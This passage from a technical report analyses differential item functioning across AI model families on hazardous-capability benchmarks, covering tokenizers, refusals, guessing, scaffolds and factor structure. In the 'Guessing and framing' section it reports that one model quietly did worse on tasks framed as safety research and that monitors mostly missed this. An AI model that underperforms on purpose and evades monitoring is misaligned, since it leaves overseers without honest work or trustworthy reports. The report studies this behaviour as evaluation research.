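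Evaluators can look for material that a model recognises by rewriting it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a classic conformity experiment run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model showed a 46% conformity effect with the familiar material, but only 4% when the researchers replaced the surface content. This experiment measured behaviour rather than capability, but evaluators could rewrite CyBench tasks in the same way and check whether some families' scores fall more than others'.

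Practice on a test's format can raise scores even if a model has never seen the items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this in 56 base models, which had not yet gone through instruction tuning. They grouped the models by whether training took place before or after November 2023, around the time developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare the groups at equal training compute, they fitted

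$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat chance, and $r$ is the accuracy of random answers. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead.

Newer models led older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap was small and not statistically significant.

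Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests that newer models' advantage comes from the question format rather than from leaked questions. Evaluators usually score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by the probability a model assigns to each answer's text. Newer models had no apparent advantage on these tests until the researchers turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice. If leaked questions had caused the advantage, it should have appeared in both formats.

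This comes close to showing DIF by item type, although the groups are eras rather than model families and equal compute does not guarantee equal ability. In a test that mixed the two formats, the multiple-choice items would favour families with more practice at that format. WMDP is entirely multiple-choice, so the advantage would raise a family's whole score and look like greater hazardous knowledge.

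Fine-tuning all models alike before a test has since become a method in its own right. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models across 24 benchmarks and found that the method brought conflicting rankings from different benchmarks into closer agreement. But the choice of practice data matters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four data sets, and its accuracy on a standard test varied by more than 16% depending on the data set.

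Their alternative needs no separate practice data. A model trains on one question with its answer, and then on the test's own questions, using the model's own most common answer to each as the target. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led their base model by 27 points on average, but the lead nearly disappeared after this training. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Familiarity may not explain all 27 points, because the original scores came from several papers whose test set-ups may have differed. The extra training may also have taught the base model some mathematics.

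Nobody has shown the same effect on a dangerous-capability suite. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that rankings give developers a reason to train for particular benchmarks. Developers have less reason to train for dangerous-capability tests, where a high score may delay a release. But training on ordinary multiple-choice questions and hacking competitions could still raise scores on those tests.

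Developers also remove material from training data. Reflection AI says it excluded exploit collections and malware source code when training Beam. If exploitation tasks are harder for Beam than for models that match it on other cyber tasks, those tasks may show DIF even though exploitation skill is part of the construct.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into the units, or tokens, that a language model processes. Two models with different tokenizers can receive the same text as different token sequences, some of which are harder to work with. Comparing existing families cannot isolate this effect, because they also differ in training data and architecture.

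In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers, which came from existing families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They tested the models on simple questions and on versions of those questions with altered spelling, notation or formatting, then measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost.

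With scientific diagrams and notation, the model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost 10% of its accuracy and the model with the Tekken tokenizer lost 43%. If both had scored 80% on the plain questions, they would have scored 72% and 46% with the notation. That gap is about 1.1 logits, while ETS's size threshold for its most serious DIF category is about 0.64 logits. With decorative Unicode characters, the XGLM model lost only 11% of its accuracy because its tokenizer first converts them to ordinary characters. The other 13 models lost between 51% and 61%.

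Larger models still had the problem. With the Llama tokenizer, the average loss across all alterations was 26% at 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. But Altıntaş and colleagues tested only base models on easy questions, and the science set had only 44 original questions. They left out code and harder mathematics because models of this size performed inconsistently on them.

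Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed how its input is split. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, grouped the digits from the right instead, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting code into single characters raised the model's accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9% on a task that involved choosing the correct description of a program. Since model families split digits in different ways, items with long numbers could easily favour some families over others, and exploit tasks that involve memory addresses are a plausible example.

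Families also differ in how much performance they keep when text is split into tokens in unusual ways. When Zheng and colleagues split text at random across 20 general benchmarks, a Qwen model kept 93% of its performance, a Llama model 88% and an OLMo model 73%. The more accurate models kept more of their performance, so some of this difference may reflect ability rather than family.

For code, Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, compared three families at three sizes. They rewrote programs in ways that changed the tokens but not what the programs did, and then asked the models to fix, explain or translate them. One rule added spaces after operators and punctuation in Java, with these changes in accuracy:

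| Model size | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 billion parameters | −6.1 points | +0.5 points | −4.5 points |
| 7–8 billion | −8.3 points | −1.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Over 30 billion | −0.4 points | −0.1 points | −1.0 points |

In the middle row, the change lowers Llama's performance by about 0.35 logits and Qwen's by only 0.05. The families hardly differ in the bottom row, which is more relevant to frontier models. Small average changes can still hide effects on individual items. Across all the rewriting rules, the largest Qwen model switched between right and wrong on about 6% of the altered programs, and many of the gains and losses cancelled out.

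Models from the same developer may use different tokenizers. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of their vocabulary, whereas Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder have identical tokenizers. Evaluators also can't easily predict which family a tokenizer will disadvantage. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) analysed 159 models in nine languages and found no measure of tokenizer quality that consistently predicted performance across families and tasks.

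The evidence on biological sequences comes from specialised models. *In Search of Lost DNA Sequence Pretraining* (2026) compares three ways of splitting DNA, and the one that cuts it into non-overlapping words performed significantly worse than the other two. There seems to be no comparable controlled study of general-purpose models on DNA or protein sequences. In agentic tasks, tools may reduce any effect of how the sequence is split, because a model can use a Python program to process the sequence instead of handling it token by token.

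### Refusals and partial refusals

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Capability tests usually count a refusal as a failure, so a family that refuses more can seem less capable. The effect should be largest on items that sound most dangerous.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's coding model, Code World Model, with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On CyBench, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave what Meta calls soft refusals, in which it outlined a strategy but did not carry it out. It solved none of the hard tasks, while each of the other models solved 12.5% of them. Meta suggests that soft refusals may have contributed to this result. However, the reported percentages imply that there were only eight hard tasks, so the difference is one task. Overall, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 tasks,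 more than any of the other models.

Explicit refusals were rare on the multiple-choice hazard tests. On WMDP, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.45% of the cybersecurity questions, 0.63% of the biology questions and 1.72% of the chemistry questions. Its highest rates were 3.75% and 3.29% on the two parts of BioKnowledge, Meta's test of laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The other three models refused no questions on these tests, except that the Code World Model refused 0.12% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The report gives conflicting refusal rates for gpt-oss-120b on BioProtocol, another Meta test. The rate is 3–4% in the main text but 0% in the detailed appendix table.

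These refusals could matter more for individual items than for total scores. On the single-answer part of BioKnowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5%. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 79.5%, a change smaller than the 5.3-point margin of error. But if it refused the same seven or eight of the 200 questions every time, those questions would show severe DIF.

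Beam refused 4.9% of the time on World-Class Biology, a test of advanced research problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Excluding refusals raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank among 13 models from eighth to sixth. Reflection AI cautions that excluding refusals may mean comparing models on different questions. On three other SecureBio tests, covering molecular biology, virology and human pathogens, Reflection AI did not separate refusals from wrong answers. Even on World-Class Biology, it counted only explicit refusals, so a soft refusal would look like a lack of knowledge.

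Models differ much more on requests designed to test refusal. Reflection AI gave the same 13 models 398 high-risk biological requests from SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark. The open model Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. A capability test with similar wording would partly measure refusal. But a task's danger alone does not predict whether a model will refuse it. Beam never refused an agentic task that involved getting DNA sequences past biosecurity screening.

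### Guessing and framing

Post-training also affects whether a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

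On four-option questions, a model that guesses on 59% of the questions it does not know will get about 15% of them right by luck, while a model that guesses on 4% will get only 1% right. With 15% and 1% as the guessing parameters in the three-parameter model, the first model has an advantage of 12 percentage points when both models' abilities are two logits below the question's difficulty. The advantage shrinks to less than 2 points when both are two logits above it. This would be non-uniform DIF on multiple-choice items, and capture-the-flag tasks would not show it.

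The real effect on hazard tests may be much smaller. These tests often instruct models to choose an option, and a model that declines to state a fact may still pick a letter. Guessing also helps less in the SecureBio tests that Reflection AI used for molecular biology, virology and human pathogens, because an answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement from a list of four to ten and no false ones.

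How a task is described can affect a model's performance even when the work stays the same. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported an experiment with matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research, a gap of roughly half a logit. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

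This resembles DIF more closely than most of the other evidence, because the tasks were matched and the framing affected one model but not the other. But two models are too few to establish a difference between families, and both come from the same developer. The result also concerns willingness to do the work, not hazardous capability. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so removing explicit refusals from the results would not have corrected the scores. Scores could plausibly drop in the same way on cyber tasks that describe an attack. If many items shared that framing, post-training could create a separate factor.

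### Answer formats

Testing software has to find the answer in a model's text, and a model family's habits can make this harder. For the three SecureBio tests scored by exact match, Reflection AI used the Inspect AI framework, whose instructions asked for the word "ANSWER" followed by "$LETTERS", a placeholder for the chosen options. Some models copied the dollar sign along with their choice, and the software treated clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign from all models' answers before scoring them. Its account of this fix doesn't include scores with the sign left in, so the size of the effect is unknown.

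For models that copy the sign, an error like this can affect any question in a test, so no single item may stand out. Those models would seem weak in the subject being tested, such as virology. Much better performance on a free-response test of similar knowledge would be a clue to the error.

In Meta's evaluation, Llama 4 Maverick and the Code World Model occasionally wrote malformed answers to multiple-choice questions. Meta attributed this to the test format rather than a lack of knowledge, and used another language model to extract their final choices before scoring.

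Some evaluators avoid written answers. For WMDP's chemistry questions, Reflection AI compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A to D. This prevents refusals and unreadable answers from affecting the score. But it also prevents models from working through the problem before answering, which could disadvantage families that rely heavily on written reasoning.

### Test set-up

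In agentic tests, the prompts, tools and scaffold can change scores by more than the gap between leading models. With a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in interactive environments. It scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

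Astra trails Fable by about 9 points on the standard set-up, but Astra's score varies by 30 points between set-ups. Fable might also improve with a set-up adapted to it, so this variation does not show that the standard set-up disadvantages Astra more than Fable. Even if only Astra improved, we could not tell from total scores whether its results had changed more on some tasks than on others.

Using the same set-up for every model can still put some families at a disadvantage. To make the comparison fair, Meta ran all four models on its cyber tasks with the same simple agent, which offered only Bash and Python, and told them never to use their native function calling. This restriction could hurt a family trained mainly on its own function-calling format more than one trained to write code blocks.

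Small changes to prompts can shift results across several tests. Meta tried six system prompts with the Code World Model on subsets of four biology tests. Removing the default prompt raised the model's scores on all four by 2 to 4 points. Meta then used no system prompt for the text-only chemistry and biology tests.

Evaluators must also decide how to score attempts in which a model misuses its tools. In a DNA-design task, two of Beam's 30 attempts timed out after repeated tool calls with incorrect arguments. Reflection AI excluded both and reported a pass rate of 82.1%. Counting them as failures would give 76.7%. Which figure to use depends on whether correct tool use is part of the capability the task is meant to measure.

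## Do hazard scores reflect one capability or several?

A single score for cyber capability is easiest to interpret if all the tasks behind it depend on one attribute. If some tasks also draw on a second attribute, and model families differ in it, those tasks will show DIF. Factor analysis estimates how many such attributes underlie a set of responses. Most of the evidence on AI models concerns general ability, and some concerns refusals and other safety behaviour. For hazardous capability, Meta's results for four models offer some hints.

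### One-factor, correlated-factor and bifactor structures

In a one-factor structure, every item depends on the same general factor. In a correlated-factor structure, each test has its own factor, and these factors can correlate. For example, models that are good at web exploitation may also tend to be good at cryptography. In a bifactor structure, each item depends on a general factor and on a specific factor shared only by items in the same test. In the standard version, all these factors are uncorrelated.

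| Structure | Score of model $i$ on item $j$ in test $k$ |
|---|---|
| One factor | $x_{ij}=\tau_j+\lambda_j g_i+\delta_{ij}$ |
| Correlated factors | $x_{ij}=\tau_j+\lambda_j f_{ik}+\delta_{ij}$ |
| Bifactor | $x_{ij}=\tau_j+\lambda_j g_i+\gamma_j s_{ik}+\delta_{ij}$ |

Here $g$ is the general factor, $f_k$ is the factor for test $k$, and $s_k$ is what is specific to test $k$ after accounting for $g$. $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the loadings, and $\tau$ and $\delta$ are the intercept and residual, as before.

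These structures can predict different correlations between items. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on its specific factor, with all variances equal to 1. Two items in the same test then correlate at 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65, and two items in different tests correlate at 0.7² = 0.49. A single factor with equal loadings cannot produce both correlations, but correlated factors can if every loading is 0.81 and the factors correlate at 0.75. The data therefore cannot show whether models have a general ability plus specific skills or several related skills.

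### Comparing structures by fit and prediction

Fit indices measure how closely a structure reproduces the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the structure's complexity, and values below about 0.06 conventionally count as good. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the structure fits than one in which all items are uncorrelated, and values above 0.95 count as good. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that these cut-offs come from samples of 200 to 500 with fewer than 30 items, so they may not suit data on thousands of AI models.

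Adding factors usually improves fit even when the extra factors only capture noise. Information criteria such as AIC and BIC therefore penalise extra parameters. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

Held-out prediction tests a structure on results not used to fit it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, withheld one of 19 reasoning subtasks at a time and estimated the models' factor scores from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask to predict the top 20%. Evaluators face a similar problem when they forecast a stronger model's hazardous capability from weaker models' results.

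As a further check, Hardy and colleagues shuffle the items among the tests at random and refit the structure. If the fit hardly changes, it came mostly from the structure's flexibility rather than from how the items group into tests.

### How a neglected skill produces DIF

Suppose a cyber task depends on the intended ability $\theta$, which is exploiting vulnerabilities, and on a second skill $\eta$, which is using a debugger. The log-odds that a model from family A passes are

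$$a_1\theta+a_2\eta+\tau$$

Now take a model from family B with the same $\theta$ but a debugging skill that is lower by $d$. Its log-odds are

$$a_1\theta+a_2(\eta-d)+\tau$$

The first expression minus the second is $a_2d$, the task's DIF. With $a_2=0.5$ and $d=1$, the task is half a logit harder for family B. If the model from A has a 50% chance of passing, the model from B has a 38% chance. The delta on the ETS scale is about −1.2, large enough for ETS category B if the sample is big enough to confirm it.

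If debugging skill also varies within each family with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over that variation reduces the DIF slightly, to about 0.48 logits. The DIF is uniform if the gap in debugging skill between families is the same at every ability level. If the gap grows from zero among weak models to 2 among strong ones, the DIF grows from zero to 1 logit.

DIF occurs only if both $a_2$ and $d$ differ from zero. A task can require several skills without showing DIF if, among models matched on the intended ability, the average level of the other skills is the same in each family.

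Analysts often match on the total score, which reflects both skills. Suppose that $a_1=1$ for all 40 tasks in a suite, and that $a_2$ is 0.5 for the half that need the debugger and zero for the rest. Models with equal totals then have roughly equal values of $\theta+0.25\eta$. If family B's models are one unit lower on $\eta$, they must be 0.25 higher on $\theta$ to get the same total. The debugger tasks will look 0.25 logits harder for B and the other tasks 0.25 logits easier. If all 40 tasks needed the debugger equally, the analyst would find no DIF.

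Hardy and colleagues prove that a neglected skill also makes the items it affects covary, even after the analyst accounts for the intended factors. The covariance between two such items is the product of their loadings on the skill times the skill's variance. For two debugger tasks this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, which is a correlation of only about 0.07 on the logit scale. An analyst with 40 models would have little chance of noticing it, although the DIF on each task is half a logit.

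A second attribute can separate models that otherwise score alike, as an experiment on general ability shows. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave models 200 abstract puzzles in two formats. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same on the multiple-choice version, at 54% and 56%. When the models had to write out their own answers, GPT-5 rose to 60.5% and Claude fell to 38.5%, which shifted the gap between them by about one logit. The second attribute may have been written reasoning, because the researchers had switched off Claude's reasoning mode after it used up the output limit on these puzzles.

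### The case for one dominant factor

Haznitrama and colleagues also analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding, long documents and tool use. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark loaded highly on it, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Models that do well on science questions therefore usually do well on coding too.

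The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains. The general factor leaves 11% of the variance unexplained for GPQA Diamond, 30% for Terminal-Bench and 41% for Humanity's Last Exam. Of the ten benchmarks, Terminal-Bench is probably the closest to a cyber evaluation because it uses command-line tasks. Some of the unexplained variance is noise, and some may reflect more specific skills. None of the ten benchmarks measures hazardous capability. Benchmark totals can also conceal DIF when some items favour one family and others favour another.

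The size of the general factor also depends on how the analyst models the scores. Kearns first fitted a linear factor model to the 19 subtasks, and one factor explained 72% of their shared variance. AI models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. When Kearns included size and replaced the linear relationship with a logistic curve, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

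Using a logistic curve seems to have made more difference than including model size, because the logistic version without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). A straight line treats a rise from 50% to 60% the same as a rise from 85% to 95%, although the second is nearly three times as large in logits. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

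### The case for several factors

Hardy and colleagues studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on six general-ability benchmarks. They repeatedly drew small random samples of items from each benchmark and fitted the competing structures to each sample. The table gives median results. The last column gives the probability that a structure ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure in held-out data, where 0.5 is chance.

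| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One separate, uncorrelated factor per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The most flexible structure fits best but predicts only slightly better than chance, which is a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the standard bifactor structure, which predicts best. However, it outperforms the separate factors by only 0.01, and even the single general factor predicts only a little worse. The separate factors' very poor fit is stronger evidence against them, since they cannot explain why models that do well on one benchmark do well on others.

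No structure reaches the conventional CFI threshold of 0.95, so they all leave some relationships between items unexplained. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, the bifactor structure's CFI fell by only about 0.05, which suggests that benchmark names are a poor guide to the specific factors. They add that bifactor structures tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and nobody has established whether they also do so for language models.

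Post-training may affect the specific factors in different ways. Hardy and colleagues compared models by their leaderboard labels, controlling for size and contributor. Models with a chat template or instruction tuning scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. If two families had the same general ability but differed by 1.82 units on the IFEval factor, an item with a discrimination of 0.5 on that factor would show DIF of about 0.9 logits.

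This result is suggestive but hard to interpret. The MuSR difference varied a lot between item samples, while the IFEval difference was very stable. Models that had a separate label for chat training on human preferences showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.84 lower on the IFEval factor and 0.52 higher on the MuSR factor. The two labels can overlap, and Hardy and colleagues warn that the leaderboard's labels are unreliable and that their estimates are not causal.

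A separate analysis in *AI Cartography* divides the variance in benchmark scores among several sources. It groups models by architecture (the base model and its generation), contributor (mainly the account that submitted the model) and deployment (the type of tuning and format). The published shares add up to 27% of the variance for differences between these groups that hold across all benchmarks, and another 15% for differences that depend on the benchmark, such as one architecture doing unusually well in mathematics. The individual shares are rough because many combinations of groups contain few models, but they suggest that a group's advantage depends quite heavily on the choice of test.

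### Safety behaviour has at least two dimensions

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. These benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth, so the findings concern safety behaviour rather than hazardous capability. The researchers fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the ability estimates for the 134 models with complete data.

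A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The CFI exceeded 0.95 only with three factors.

- Refusal strictness separates models that refuse readily from models that answer readily. HarmBench and two similar tests are at one end of this factor. At the other end is OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that merely look harmful.
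- Truthfulness combines a test of common misconceptions with a test of refusing risky questions. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm combines a set of plainly harmful requests with a set of health questions. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

The third factor is less certain than the first two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted several dimensions directly to the items, the held-out log-likelihood rose by 14,718 with the second dimension and by 6,794 with the third, but the two-dimensional model had the best BIC. They therefore treat "at least two dimensions" as the robust conclusion.

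An average can be misleading even when one factor, such as refusal strictness, explains several tests well. Models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the two scores cancels much of their shared variation. Refusal strictness could also be the second skill in a test of hazardous capability, with a negative $a_2$ for tasks that sound dangerous.

### Cyber and biology scores in Meta's evaluation

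Meta's comparison of four models covered both hazardous knowledge and practical tasks.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity questions | 70.5% | 69.0% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| CyBench tasks solved | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Hack The Box, average steps completed | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.0% | 41.9% |
| WMDP biology questions | 86.4% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
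| BioLP-Bench | 15.9% | 12.5% | 17.7% | 25.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.3% | 25.7% | 23.8% | 40.7% |

Llama came first on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and gpt-oss came last, but on CyBench they swapped places. If both tests measured one cyber capability without error, the order should have stayed the same.

The WMDP gap of 9 points is far larger than the margins of error, about 2 points for each model. On CyBench, gpt-oss solved only four more tasks than Llama. Llama solved one hard task and gpt-oss solved none, so gpt-oss solved at least five tasks that Llama did not. Even the most lopsided split possible, five to one, gives a p-value of 0.22 in a sign test.

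The evidence for a reversal is a little stronger than the evidence for the CyBench gap alone. gpt-oss trails Llama by 0.4 logits on WMDP and leads by 0.6 on CyBench. The total swing is 1.0 logits, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 2.1.

Refusals do not seem to explain the swing, because gpt-oss refused far too few WMDP cybersecurity questions to account for 9 points. Correcting for its soft refusals on CyBench would raise its score there and make the reversal larger.

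The scoring rule could have contributed. Meta counted a CyBench task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task has an 89% chance of getting credit for it, so this rule favours models whose results vary from one attempt to the next.

The reversal may also reflect a difference between knowing about attacks and carrying them out. Llama and Qwen3-Coder, the two largest models, did best on the WMDP questions. In *AI Cartography*, larger models also scored higher on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, while size made little difference to the factors specific to two reasoning tests.

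Results from Hack The Box, a platform for practising attacks on computers, fit this explanation only loosely. None of the models fully compromised any of the ten machines, but Llama completed more of the intermediate steps than gpt-oss. Meta told the models which kinds of vulnerability were present and gave them the result of any step they failed. That help may have made the test depend more on knowledge and less on planning, though soft refusals could also have lowered gpt-oss's results.

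The biology results are statistically stronger. Llama and gpt-oss scored within 0.1 points of each other on the WMDP questions, but gpt-oss led by 9 points on BioLP-Bench, where models look for mistakes in laboratory protocols, and by 13 points on the Virology Capabilities Test, where they troubleshoot experiments. Each of these two gaps is about 0.6 logits, which chance alone would rarely produce. gpt-oss also outscored Llama on four other biology tests, but by less than the margins of error.

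The two models match on one test and score far apart on others, which is close to the situation in the derivation. Finding a fault in an experiment may require a skill that recalling facts does not. Meta ran gpt-oss at a high reasoning setting and lists no such setting for the other models, so extra written reasoning could partly explain the gap. The WMDP biology questions may also be too easy to separate two models that both score 86%.

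Four models are too few to establish how many capabilities these tests measure. Once each test's average is subtracted, three factors can always reproduce four models' scores exactly, no matter how many tests the models take. A useful factor analysis of biology, chemistry or cyber tasks would need results from many more models on the same items.

### Why a general factor does not guarantee invariance

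A strong general factor means that models that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others, which can be true even if some tasks show DIF. Making a task half a logit harder for every model in one family changes the task's intercept in that family, but not its loading. A factor analysis within each family could therefore find the same single factor with the same loadings, even though the task shows DIF. The test would then have metric invariance but not scalar invariance.

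The problem may not show up when the families are pooled. Suppose two equally large families have the same average ability, and the standard deviation of ability across all the models is 3 logits. As in the derivation, the families differ by one unit on a second skill, and a task has $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0.5$. Ability contributes 3² = 9 to the variance in the task's log-odds. Each family is half a unit from the overall average on the second skill, so that skill contributes only (0.5 × 0.5)² = 0.0625. Ability accounts for more than 99% of the combined variance, yet the task is half a logit harder for one family.

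DIF could also be much larger. If $a_2$ were 1 and the families differed by 2 units, ability would still account for 90% of the variance, but the DIF would be 2 logits. If a model from the first family had a 50% chance of passing, an equally able model from the second would have a 12% chance.

The general factor looks so dominant partly because these pools contain both very weak and very strong models. If the models' abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.5 logits, ability would account for 80% of the variance in the original example instead of 99%. Comparisons between leading models often cover a similarly narrow range. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues replaced the overall score with an estimate of the general factor that accounted for size, tuning and contributor. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top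 1% stayed there.

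## What have direct tests between groups of models found?

Researchers have tested for DIF between model families on refusal behaviour and general ability. They don't seem to have published a test on WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test, CyBench or a similar suite, so the evidence about hazardous capability is indirect. It comes from comparing model families on other subjects, models with humans, and the same models under different prompts.

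### OpenAI and Anthropic models on a refusal test

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, by Stewart, Botter and colleagues, audited HarmBench using results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. HarmBench tests refusal, so the findings do not concern hazardous capability. Models passed 67% of HarmBench items on average. Three other data sets on the leaderboard could also have measured refusal, but their average pass rates of 92–94% left too little variation to analyse.

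The response matrix covers 81 models and 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in longer scenarios, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judged the answers, and an answer passed only if both gave it the top safety score. Both judges are also among the 81 models, so a judge that scores its own family's answers generously could create DIF.

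Stewart and colleagues first checked whether one dimension could explain the responses. They fitted each statistical model to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the other 20%. They measured the error by log-loss, which is lower when the statistical model gives higher probabilities to the actual responses.

| Statistical model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 |
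| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Three factors (direct, embedded, copyright) | 0.258 |
| Seven factors (one per subject, such as cybercrime) | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 means giving the actual result a typical probability of about 72%, and a log-loss of 0.258 means about 77%. The three-factor model outperformed the best one-dimensional model in all five random splits of the data. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-factor model to the seven-factor model, which predicts almost equally well but has more parameters.

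Copyright items account for much of the separation between the factors. The factors for direct and embedded requests correlate at 0.79, while the copyright factor correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's answer to a copyright item depends mostly on whether it memorised the text during training. When they removed these items, two factors still predicted better than one, but the second factor reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

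One set of DIF tests compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matched in three ability bands. Another compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones. The table shows how many items had DIF above the strict cut-off, which was derived from 5,000 simulated matrices.

| Models matched on | OpenAI vs Anthropic: Mantel-Haenszel | OpenAI vs Anthropic: logistic regression | Closed vs open, either method |
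|---|---|---|---|
| A single score | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Three scores, one per type of request | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Seven scores, one per subject | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The closed models passed 77.6% of the items on average and the open models 50.7%, but no item exceeded the cut-off for differential item functioning. Between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, 13 items exceeded it, even though their averages were much closer, at 86.6% and 88.9%. The closed-versus-open result does not show that individual families are comparable, because each group mixes several developers whose differences could cancel out.

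With seven scores, both Mantel-Haenszel flags and four of the five logistic flags are on cybercrime items. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because each subject has a 5% chance of a false flag, and the chance of at least one among seven is about 30% if the tests are independent. The two methods use the same responses, so their agreement adds little evidence. Even if the difference is real, it concerns how readily models refuse cybercrime requests.

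### Why narrower matching removed most of the flags

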